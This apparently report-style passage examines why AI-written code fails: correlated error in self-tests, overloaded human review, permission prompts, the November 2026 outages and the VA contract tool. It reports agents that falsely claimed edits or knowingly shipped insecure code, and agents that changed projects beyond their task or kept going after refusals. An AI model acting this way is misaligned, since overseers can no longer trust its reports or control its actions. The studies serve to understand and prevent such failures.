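The difference seems to be smaller in real projects. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for code that developers had labelled as AI-generated, for example in a comment saying that ChatGPT wrote it. They compared it with code of similar length in the same project and language, from before the project's first labelled use of AI. Across more than 50 measures, the differences were rather small, and much smaller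 than earlier studies had found in less realistic settings. Differences in security varied by language. Mao and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that developers use AI carefully.

The two studies are compatible because they examined code at different stages. Improta and colleagues tested models' output before anyone had looked at it, while Mao and colleagues tested code that developers had chosen to keep, often after editing it. Developers who label their AI-generated code may also be more careful than most. A hospital that wants to compare models needs evidence about their unedited output. To find out whether its released software has become worse, it needs evidence about the code developers kept, preferably from its own projects.

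Both comparisons rely on automatic analysis, so they mostly cover defects that an organisation could find by running similar tools. Neither would include the dosing program's missing conversion, because no general-purpose scanner can detect that the number from a scale is in pounds.

### When the same model writes the code and checks it

If the same model writes and checks the code, its tests and reviews may miss such a mistake because they can repeat the same misreading of the request, a problem called correlated error.

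In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how faulty code earlier in a conversation affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty programs that models had written for standard programming exercises, choosing faults that were relatively hard to detect. Five models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then wrote tests for these programs, either in the same conversation, straight after the faulty code, or in a new conversation that included only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

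The models' tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model had just written the code, and 25% when it had seen only the description. All five models did worse when they had just written the code. In related experiments, models saw the faulty code and were asked to reason step by step or check their own tests, but this did not eliminate the difference.

A likely explanation is that models treat the existing code as a guide to the right answer. A model that writes a test after reading the hospital's dosing code may use the child whose weight arrives as "44" and record the wrong dose, 440 milligrams, as the expected result, so the test passes because of the defect. Konstantinou and colleagues found many tests that exercised the fault without detecting it, which fits this explanation, although they did not examine the expected results directly.

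Line coverage, a common measure of testing, would not have revealed the problem. It is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, and it was about 95% or higher in nearly every arrangement, including those that detected the fewest faults. A hospital's tests could therefore run nearly every line of its code and still accept the wrong dose as correct.

Starting from the description helped, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had chosen difficult ones. The models may also have misread the description in the same way twice.

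AI reviews can have the same problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent was supposed to correct another's hardware designs but accepted its errors, because both had learned from the same training data. It also cites a 2025 study in which models' errors clustered much more tightly than human errors. Having several AI reviewers vote may not help, since the majority can share a mistake and outvote the one that got it right. The paper proposes checking code against a specification that does not come from the code or the model.

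Some invented figures show how much correlated error can matter. Suppose a model's code contains 20 serious defects, of which 10 are slips and 10 are misreadings of the requirement. The model's tests and its review each catch 80% of the slips and none of the misreadings, so each finds 8 of the 20 defects, or 40%. If the two checks were fully independent, an average of 20 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2 defects would escape both. But both miss all 10 misreadings, so those escape along with an average of 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 slips, for a total of 10.4. A third such check by the same model would reduce that total only to 10.1, whereas an average of 4.3 defects would escape three fully independent checks.

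If the same model wrote the code and then the tests, both may contain the same error, so passing those tests is weak evidence that the hospital's process was sound. The model got the requirement wrong, but the hospital also chose to rely on the model's own tests. Somebody could have written a few tests from the requirement before any code existed, which would have been a reasonable safeguard to expect for a program that calculates children's doses.

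### The model or the specification?

When a defect has passed competent checks, an investigator still has to find out whether the model had enough information, because more information can greatly change the same model's results. For *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to build complete programs from short descriptions, in one attempt and without an agent's tools. No model passed more than 45% of the functional tests overall. On one project, GPT-5.2 passed 17% when given just the description, but 67% when also told how to name and arrange the program's parts. The tests looked for particular names that the model could not have guessed.

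The undeclared settings in the study by Mothukuri and Parizi fit the same pattern. They occurred 12 times in 264 attempts when the models had limited or automatically selected information about the project, and never in the 72 attempts when the models had the files the task required. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of these defects began with the person or software that selected the files, which in a coding agent is often the harness.

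It is not always obvious how much a specification needs to include. One issue that Jiang and colleagues used mentioned only one type of error, but the tests required the program to handle two. All three models consistently failed until the researchers warned them that issue descriptions can be incomplete, and then they all succeeded. The description was clearly deficient, but the warning did not name the second error, and a careful programmer might have thought of it unprompted.

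The cause is clearer when the agent notes the problem in its log. Deng and colleagues found that in 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent acknowledged the risk, sometimes in a warning to the user, and still delivered the insecure code. A fuller specification might have changed what the agent did, but missing information does not explain these failures.

For the hospital, the answer still depends on whether the requirement and the files covered the connected scales. If they did not, even independent tests based on that requirement would probably have missed them. The hospital would then need to ask who wrote the requirement and whether they had spoken to anyone at the clinic.

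## How well does human review work when AI increases the number of changes?

Someone reviewing the hospital's dosing program might remember the connected scales even if they are missing from the requirement and from the model's code and tests. Human reviewers are valuable partly because they know things that aren't in the files. But noticing what is missing takes time, and coding agents give reviewers much more to read.

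AI can weaken review in other ways besides adding to the workload. Generated code often looks finished even when it is wrong. The developer who submits it may not be able to explain it, because an agent made most of the decisions. And as changes pile up, the colleagues and managers waiting for them press reviewers to approve.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

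The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If every change were of median size, each reviewer would now get about three and a half times as much code.

The company coped mainly by having AI tools review the code. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table below applies these percentages to the growth in volume. The results are approximate because the percentages and the totals may not cover exactly the same months.

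| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and silent approvals nearly tripled. The record doesn't show whether a reviewer who silently approved a change read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or didn't read it at all.

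Reviewers' main difficulty was the number of changes. They do not seem to have checked code less carefully because AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

### What the reversion figures show

When a change causes trouble, developers often undo it with another pull request, called a reversion. He and colleagues found that reversions fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company, and did not rise as a share of a developer's own pull requests after that developer adopted AI. Reversions should have become more common if weaker review had let through many more bad changes.

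This is substantial evidence against the claim that quality collapses when AI greatly increases the amount of code a company produces. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from real work over 28 months, so a surge of obviously broken changes would probably have shown up. However, the company was a favourable case because it did not cap spending on AI tools and the increase in output came mostly in newer repositories.

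The number of faulty releases can rise even if their share stays the same, and the number matters more to a hospital ward than the percentage. Undoing 2% of changes means 20 reversions if there are 1,000 changes and 40 if there are 2,000. He and colleagues estimate that reversions per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. The share therefore fell, but developers still had to undo more changes.

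Reversions also miss many defects. Somebody has to notice a problem before undoing it, and a program that shows a wrong dose could run for months before anyone does. Developers may also fix a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed older defects or new ones from AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, however, developers were no more likely to open bug fixes than new features. A count of reversions also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a wrong dose.

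The missing human reviews might still have caught defects, even though the share of changes reverted stayed steady, because better models or the new AI reviewers may have made up for them. In the escaped-defect formula, the defect rate and the human detection rate could both have fallen, and we can't separate the two effects using reversions alone.

### Review at other organisations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same decline in human review across a larger set of changes, between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Where the changes showed no trace of AI, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of them, the same as before coding agents. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Human comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half for both kinds, so reviewers also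 commented less on code that people had apparently written themselves.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests that a person and an AI tool produced together received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from contributors with little ownership of the code were also merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code. This and the previous finding can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a study of conversations leaves out every change that nobody discussed. Reviewers may examine some AI-written changes closely and never look at others.

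Many managers believe that unexamined code is causing failures. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. As Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages*, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it. These are the leaders' opinions, and Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging. The 81% counts organisations with at least one such incident, so it doesn't show how common the incidents were or whether the same companies would have had fewer without AI.

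### Why reviewers accept wrong code

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error this bias can cause. People commit an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. At the hospital, a reviewer would commit an error of commission if she believed an agent's false claim, in its summary, that the program now converts all weights. She would commit an error of omission if she never thought about the scales because an AI reviewer had raised no concern about them.

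Experience does not guarantee careful review. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of people who build software with AI, describes an experienced respondent who skipped a careful review because a summary sounded confident. Some respondents' programs worked in a demonstration despite serious defects. In one case, a fix had silently turned off the checks on what users could enter. Only people who had set aside time to read the code found these defects.

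Reviewers also lose a source of help when the author does not understand a change well enough to explain why it works the way it does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices and experts worked with coding agents. The novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. So correct code is now weaker evidence that its author can answer questions about it.

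### Experiments with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch mistakes that the researchers already knew about. They asked 36 people to write short Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, and in some it visibly failed the checks provided. In others it contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

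Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the checks provided | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
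| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few participants skipped checking altogether. More often, their checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The hospital's test with a typed weight had the same limitation as rerunning the example.

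Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so the difference does not prove that slower review finds more defects. It does suggest that reviewing and repairing code properly takes longer, which is a problem when reviewers have more changes to check.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, better models could make reviewers less effective, because longer runs of correct code would separate the mistakes. Feedback may help. Participants fixed 28%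 of silent defects before they saw how their first three solutions had performed and 51% afterwards, although practice may explain part of the increase.

The experiment used small tasks that some participants considered unimportant, and people were checking work they had requested themselves, not a colleague's change, so a hospital's detection rate could be higher or lower. The fix rate also varied by defect, from 75% in the refund task to 8% in the hardest one. Still, if most competent reviewers would miss a kind of defect, there is little reason under the substitution test to blame the individual who missed it. The organisation then has to explain why it relied on review to catch it.

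### Do labels, warnings and AI reviewers help?

Reviewers spend longer on code when they are told that AI wrote it, but this may not help them find defects. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at those parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found.

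Some people distrust AI-written code even when they have no technical reason to. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. They then told participants that a person had written one of the two, although models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few said the information was their reason. So not all reviewers trust AI too much, but those who reject good code because they think AI wrote it aren't finding defects either.

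General warnings also did not stop people from relying too much on ChatGPT in an experiment that Serafini and colleagues describe in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026). The 76 participants used a version that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an insecure method of scrambling data.

Showing people what the agent did may work better. In a small experiment in *AgentStepper* (2026), participants looked for bugs in agent programs. Those who could step through an agent's actions and see each code change found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for the others. One bug caused the agent to report a successful edit it had never made, and this false report was easy to spot once the actual edits were visible. However, these bugs were in the agents themselves, not in code the agents had written for someone else.

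Many reviewers now use AI to keep up. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. But AI assistance can direct attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

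### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

When an agent acts on a live system, people often review its actions through permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to these prompts, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that agents could require a click every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a deadline three hours away.

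About three-quarters of practitioners (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% would never grant an agent full administrative access. Most were more relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if people can recognise the dangerous requests. The engineer in Amazon's December incident reportedly did not know how much the role allowed, and so may not have been able to recognise the danger.

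Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 93% of the prompts if that share were harmless. They cite a more informative experiment by Yan, in which the researcher knew which actions went beyond the agent's task. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and most of those actions went ahead with a person's explicit approval.

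Even careful approval has limits, because a permission can be broader than the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, then saw the agent continue in a different way and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. In such cases, a record that someone approved the agent's access is not evidence that they agreed to what it did.

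### The November 2026 outages

AI can also overload a process without writing any of the code that fails. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of outages hit large American companies and government agencies. Officials said the outages were not linked and attackers had not caused them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also mentions a breach of an unclassified CIA system, but that was a cyberattack unrelated to the outages.

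The explanation that drew the most attention was that organisations were rushing to fix security flaws that AI models had found. The evidence for this is much stronger for some outages than for others.

| Outage | Reported cause | Specific link to fixes for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email service | Two software bugs, one of them undetected for three months | None reported |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A problem with a router in Arkansas | None reported |
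| United Airlines | An unspecified technical problem | None reported |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | Badly implemented patches | Yes |
| National Security Agency's classified network | Badly implemented patches | Yes |

*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the causes of the first three. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the outages at the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) to patches in a statement for *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). The Washington Sun had reported that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress the same thing. That report relied on three unnamed people, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The link is therefore credible, but outsiders do not know which patches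 failed or how.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, went further and attributed the recent disruptions to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. That may explain several of the disruptions, but it doesn't obviously explain a faulty router or a bug that had gone unnoticed for three months.

The number of patches has grown. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. An organisation that installed about eight times as many fixes would expect more breakages even if each fix were as good as before, and its staff would have less time to test each one. Bank of America disclosed that it had assigned 3,000 employees and hired 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

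If the flaws were real, the models that found them did what their users asked, so finding them was not a model failure. But Forlini asks whether the tools exaggerated the danger or recommended large batches of changes that someone then approved without proper checks. Rating a minor flaw as urgent would have been a model failure that contributed to the rush, but none of the published accounts shows that this happened.

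Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called the outages "a failure of implementation". He said, "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." The hospital reviewer, whose screen never shows the scale connection, has much the same problem. On this view, the organisations should have given approvers better information and tested the patches properly before installing them.

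Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagreed. He told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws. He thinks the disruption is a necessary phase that should ease as companies fix the underlying problems, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack rather than letting it collapse.

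Steinhauer is right that waiting is risky, so an outage does not by itself prove that patching quickly was wrong. But his comparison with closing a bridge fits a planned shutdown better than an unexpected one. A transport department can warn drivers and arrange a diversion, whereas customers get no warning before an outage cuts them off from their money. Even without time for full testing, an organisation can often install a patch on a few machines first, or fix the most dangerous flaws before the rest.

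Whether a bank failed in this respect depends on how soon attackers could have exploited the flaw and how long a limited trial would have taken. If the bank could safely have waited a few days but skipped the trial, that was an organisational failure. If it expected an attack within hours, the outage may have done less harm than a delay would have.

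## What difference does it make if the people using or approving the tool are unqualified?

A bank employee deciding whether a patch can wait needs to know how attackers could use the flaw it fixes and what would happen to the bank's systems if the patch went wrong. Few people know both. After a failure, critics often say the person who used or approved an AI tool was unqualified, but they can mean different things by that.

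The person using or approving the tool may have lacked programming skill, which includes reading code, testing it and tracing an error to its source. They may have lacked subject knowledge, which covers the field the software serves, such as children's medicine or government contracts. Or they may have lacked tool knowledge, which is an understanding of how a language model goes wrong, for example by writing a test that repeats its own misreading of a request.

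At the hospital, a programmer could see that only the typing screen converts pounds to kilograms, but might never have known about the connected scales. A children's nurse could see that 440 milligrams is too much for a small child, but could not find the missing line of code. Someone who knew both medicine and programming might still trust too much in tests the model had written for its own code.

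### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for US military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, wrote a program that sent VA contracts to an OpenAI model and labelled those it classified as unnecessary "MUNCHABLE". The program flagged more than 2,000. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the flagged contracts, showed them to experts in AI and government procurement, and published its findings that June.

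Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and entrepreneur. He had never worked in health care or government and had no formal training in AI. He finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts makes it possible to sort the main faults by where they began.

| Fault | Where it began | What could have exposed it |
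|---|---|---|
| The model took an irrelevant number as a contract's value | Model | Comparing values with a public spending database |
| The program gave the model an outdated version of a contract | Design | The same comparison |
| The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words | Design | Knowing how little detail the opening pages contain |
| The prompt did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" | Design | Knowing how a hospital works |
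| Corrections to the prompt dealt only with contracts the tool had failed to flag | Design, probably at colleagues' request | Checking a sample of flagged contracts too |
| The whole review had to finish within 30 days | Organisation | Asking how long a proper review would take |

Because Lavingia built the program for the VA's own use, its design faults count against the organisation and not against an outside vendor.

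The most widely reported fault was that the tool invented contract values. It put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. This was a model failure if the right figure was on the page and the model picked another, but the model may have read the page correctly if the program had supplied an old contract. ProPublica does not say how many errors were of each kind. Either way, the program did not need a model for this step, because public databases already listed the values. Nobody needed to know about health care to spot the problem, since sorting the list by value would have shown more than a thousand contracts at the same price. An experienced engineer could have done that, so haste may explain this fault better than a lack of qualifications.

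The decision to read only the start of each contract may have been partly a result of the VA's purchasing, and not just a design mistake. The experts pointed out that OpenAI's models can take in more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for. This limited his options, although it is unclear whether that model required such a short extract.

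Subject knowledge would have made more difference to the labels themselves. For example, the tool flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model had recorded "not found" for every detail of the contract, then inferred that it covered administrative work. It should not have drawn that conclusion without any details to support it. But the contract also described the lifts as "critical safety devices", and a nurse who read that would have rejected the label immediately.

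The tool also flagged internet service for VA offices. According to Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, the model had instructions to spare "healthcare IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care". It classed the internet connection as "multiple layers removed" from that care. The vague instruction allowed this reading, but a hospital manager would know how much of a ward's work depends on the network. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters, said in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* that the prompt was based on the assumption that only people like bedside nurses were directly involved in patient care.

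The model gave more than 500 contracts the label because VA staff could supposedly do the work themselves. That assessment would have required information about which staff were available. Lavingia later said the VA would not want to cut contracts if that meant hiring many people, which a hiring freeze prevented anyway.

### The human review that Lavingia relied on

Lavingia accepted that his tool had made mistakes, which he blamed partly on a lack of time and suitable software. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He had given VA employees the whole list, with the flagged contracts at the top, and expected them to vet it. He said they later corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review".

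This is a reasonable defence if people who understood the contracts checked them properly. A crude tool can help reviewers decide what to look at first, as long as its mistakes waste only some of their time. The defence also shows that Lavingia had some tool knowledge, since he knew that the results needed checking.

According to a later ProPublica report, the VA described the checks as "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by its employees, including the subject experts responsible for each contract. But many people inside the VA said they could not see who made the final decisions. The published accounts do not show whether the reviewers read full contracts or only the model's summaries, how long they had, or how many labels they rejected. Earlier in the year, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited their response to 255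 characters. That was before Lavingia arrived, so it does not show how the later reviews went, though it is a reason to ask about them.

The number of cancellations doesn't show how reviewers treated the tool's labels either. Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees the VA identified 655 cancelled contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list. Even if all 655 had been on the list, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts would not have been cancelled by then. Reviewers may have rejected those labels, or may not have reached them yet.

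A contract on the list could also have been cancelled without the tool's influence, because the VA was reviewing all its contracts. One of the cancelled contracts was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. If a qualified official read that contract in full and cancelled it to save money, Lavingia's inexperience with health care probably made no difference, even if the decision was bad.

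Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the VA's refusal to answer questions left no reason to be confident that it had done the necessary work. He is right that outsiders cannot rely on reviews they know nothing about, but the secrecy does not show that the reviews were poor.

### Do experienced people get better results from AI?

At the VA, no engineer with health care experience built a tool that could be compared with Lavingia's. Experiments allow that kind of comparison, although most test programming skill rather than experience in a field such as health care.

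*(Im)Paired Programming* shows how AI can hide differences in skill. In its experiment, novices submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. The 54 participants, all computer science students, took a quiz that measured how much they already knew about web programming. They built a variant of noughts and crosses using either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students who had done better on the quiz produced more accurate programs with the chatbot, but nearly everyone produced an accurate program with the agent. An employer who chose reviewers based on software they had built with an agent could therefore pick people who would struggle to review it.

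The students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on questions testing how well they understood their code, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next request. The groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the first group had also done better on the initial quiz.

Programming knowledge seems to help even people who never look at the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) asked 100 students to build small graphical applications by describing them to a model, with the code hidden. Students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to build better applications, even after the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability. The correlation was 0.39, which means that test scores accounted for only about 15% of the variation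 in results. The correlation for writing skill was 0.29.

In everyday use, knowing the task may matter more than being a programmer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The researchers had a Claude model read each session and rate the user's expertise in that task. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce.

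Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The user's occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of other users.

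These figures measure who gets software finished, not who notices defects. Verified success required evidence such as a passing test or saved code, so the hospital's faulty dosing change would probably have counted as a success. The expertise ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people outside software jobs can use its product.

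People can know that generated code is unreliable and still be unable to check it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who built software by prompting AI. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality. But non-developers were more likely to give up on an error because they could not understand the code, and they were the only group in which anyone admitted never checking it before use. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an extreme case from another study, where a user pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool.

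Even among the professionals, only about 45% said they always checked the code. Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who coded more without AI checked more often. These findings rely on self-reports, but they suggest that a hospital would learn more by asking what a reviewer regularly does than by looking at their job title.

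A competent programmer can also know too little about security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants knew the researchers would assess their code's security. But only two mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not realise their finished code was insecure. Copilot, the AI assistant, had helped them write working code. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) cites a comparison by Zare and Assal in which Copilot generally had no effect on the security of code written by either novices or experienced developers.

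Earlier experiments are mainly of historical interest. *Echoes of AI* (2025) summarises several from 2023 and 2024, which found that AI saved the most time for less experienced programmers, but this does not show how well those programmers catch mistakes. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) did not select participants by security experience, so it cannot show whether such experience would have helped.

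### Does using AI stop people from learning to check it?

Many of today's reviewers learned to recognise mistakes by making and fixing their own. If new developers leave writing and fixing code to AI, they may never become good at reviewing.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people who knew the Python language but had never used a particular library (a package of ready-made code). Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group. The group with the assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

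The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. The gap also appeared among people with seven or more years of programming experience, so experienced programmers who used AI also learned less about something new.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas or code averaged 65% or more, while those who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged less than 40%. But each group had between two and seven members, and participants chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

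*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available, though this comparison, too, depends partly on who chose to ask. People asked for help more often when it cost them less.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied a much larger group, 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. The site cannot stop people from using AI, so Yao compared users' records there with whether they got into major contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with the idea that qualifying rounds for these contests admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Similarly, a hospital might learn more about its reviewers from a short exercise without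 AI than from their daily output.

None of this proves that the workforce is losing its skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the experiments that can measure learning are small, and that the vast records of AI use do not show what anyone learned. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a junior reviewer missed a defect because she had trained with AI. However, an organisation may have created a latent condition if it has new developers hand most of their work to an agent and then relies on them as reviewers a year later.

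### Subject experts who built working systems

Some non-programmers have used AI to build software that their organisations rely on. *Vibe Coding in Production* (Basgen and Frain, 2026), an article for the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, describes seven applications now in use at Emerson College in Boston. One connects more than 20 systems and lets student help-desk workers restore former students' accounts, change email access and do dozens of other jobs that previously required senior staff. Another brings together the college's floor plans, leases and utility bills.

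*How AI Coding Changes IT* (Basgen and Frain, 2026), the announcement for their conference talk, says that "two non-developers" built these two systems in a few months with about $1,000 of AI subscriptions. Basgen is in charge of technology and facilities at the college, and Frain is responsible for IT security and infrastructure, so they were well qualified to say what the systems should do and to notice when the systems did it wrong. Lavingia, by contrast, knew how to write software but not how the VA worked.

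Basgen and Frain admit to running code they have not read, but they assume it contains flaws and limit what it can do. Before coding starts, the person building a system writes a plan setting out what it is for, what it is not for and what would count as success. Someone who knows the operation thoroughly then tests the software repeatedly. All the applications share a development environment with login controls, activity logs and change history, and the facilities system gives different groups of users different access.

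*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a smaller project that followed a similar approach. A non-programmer built an application to manage school trips, a problem she knew from her own workplace. She wrote a specification and tested what the tool produced. The tool still made significant mistakes, but she knew what a correct result looked like and got the mistakes corrected.

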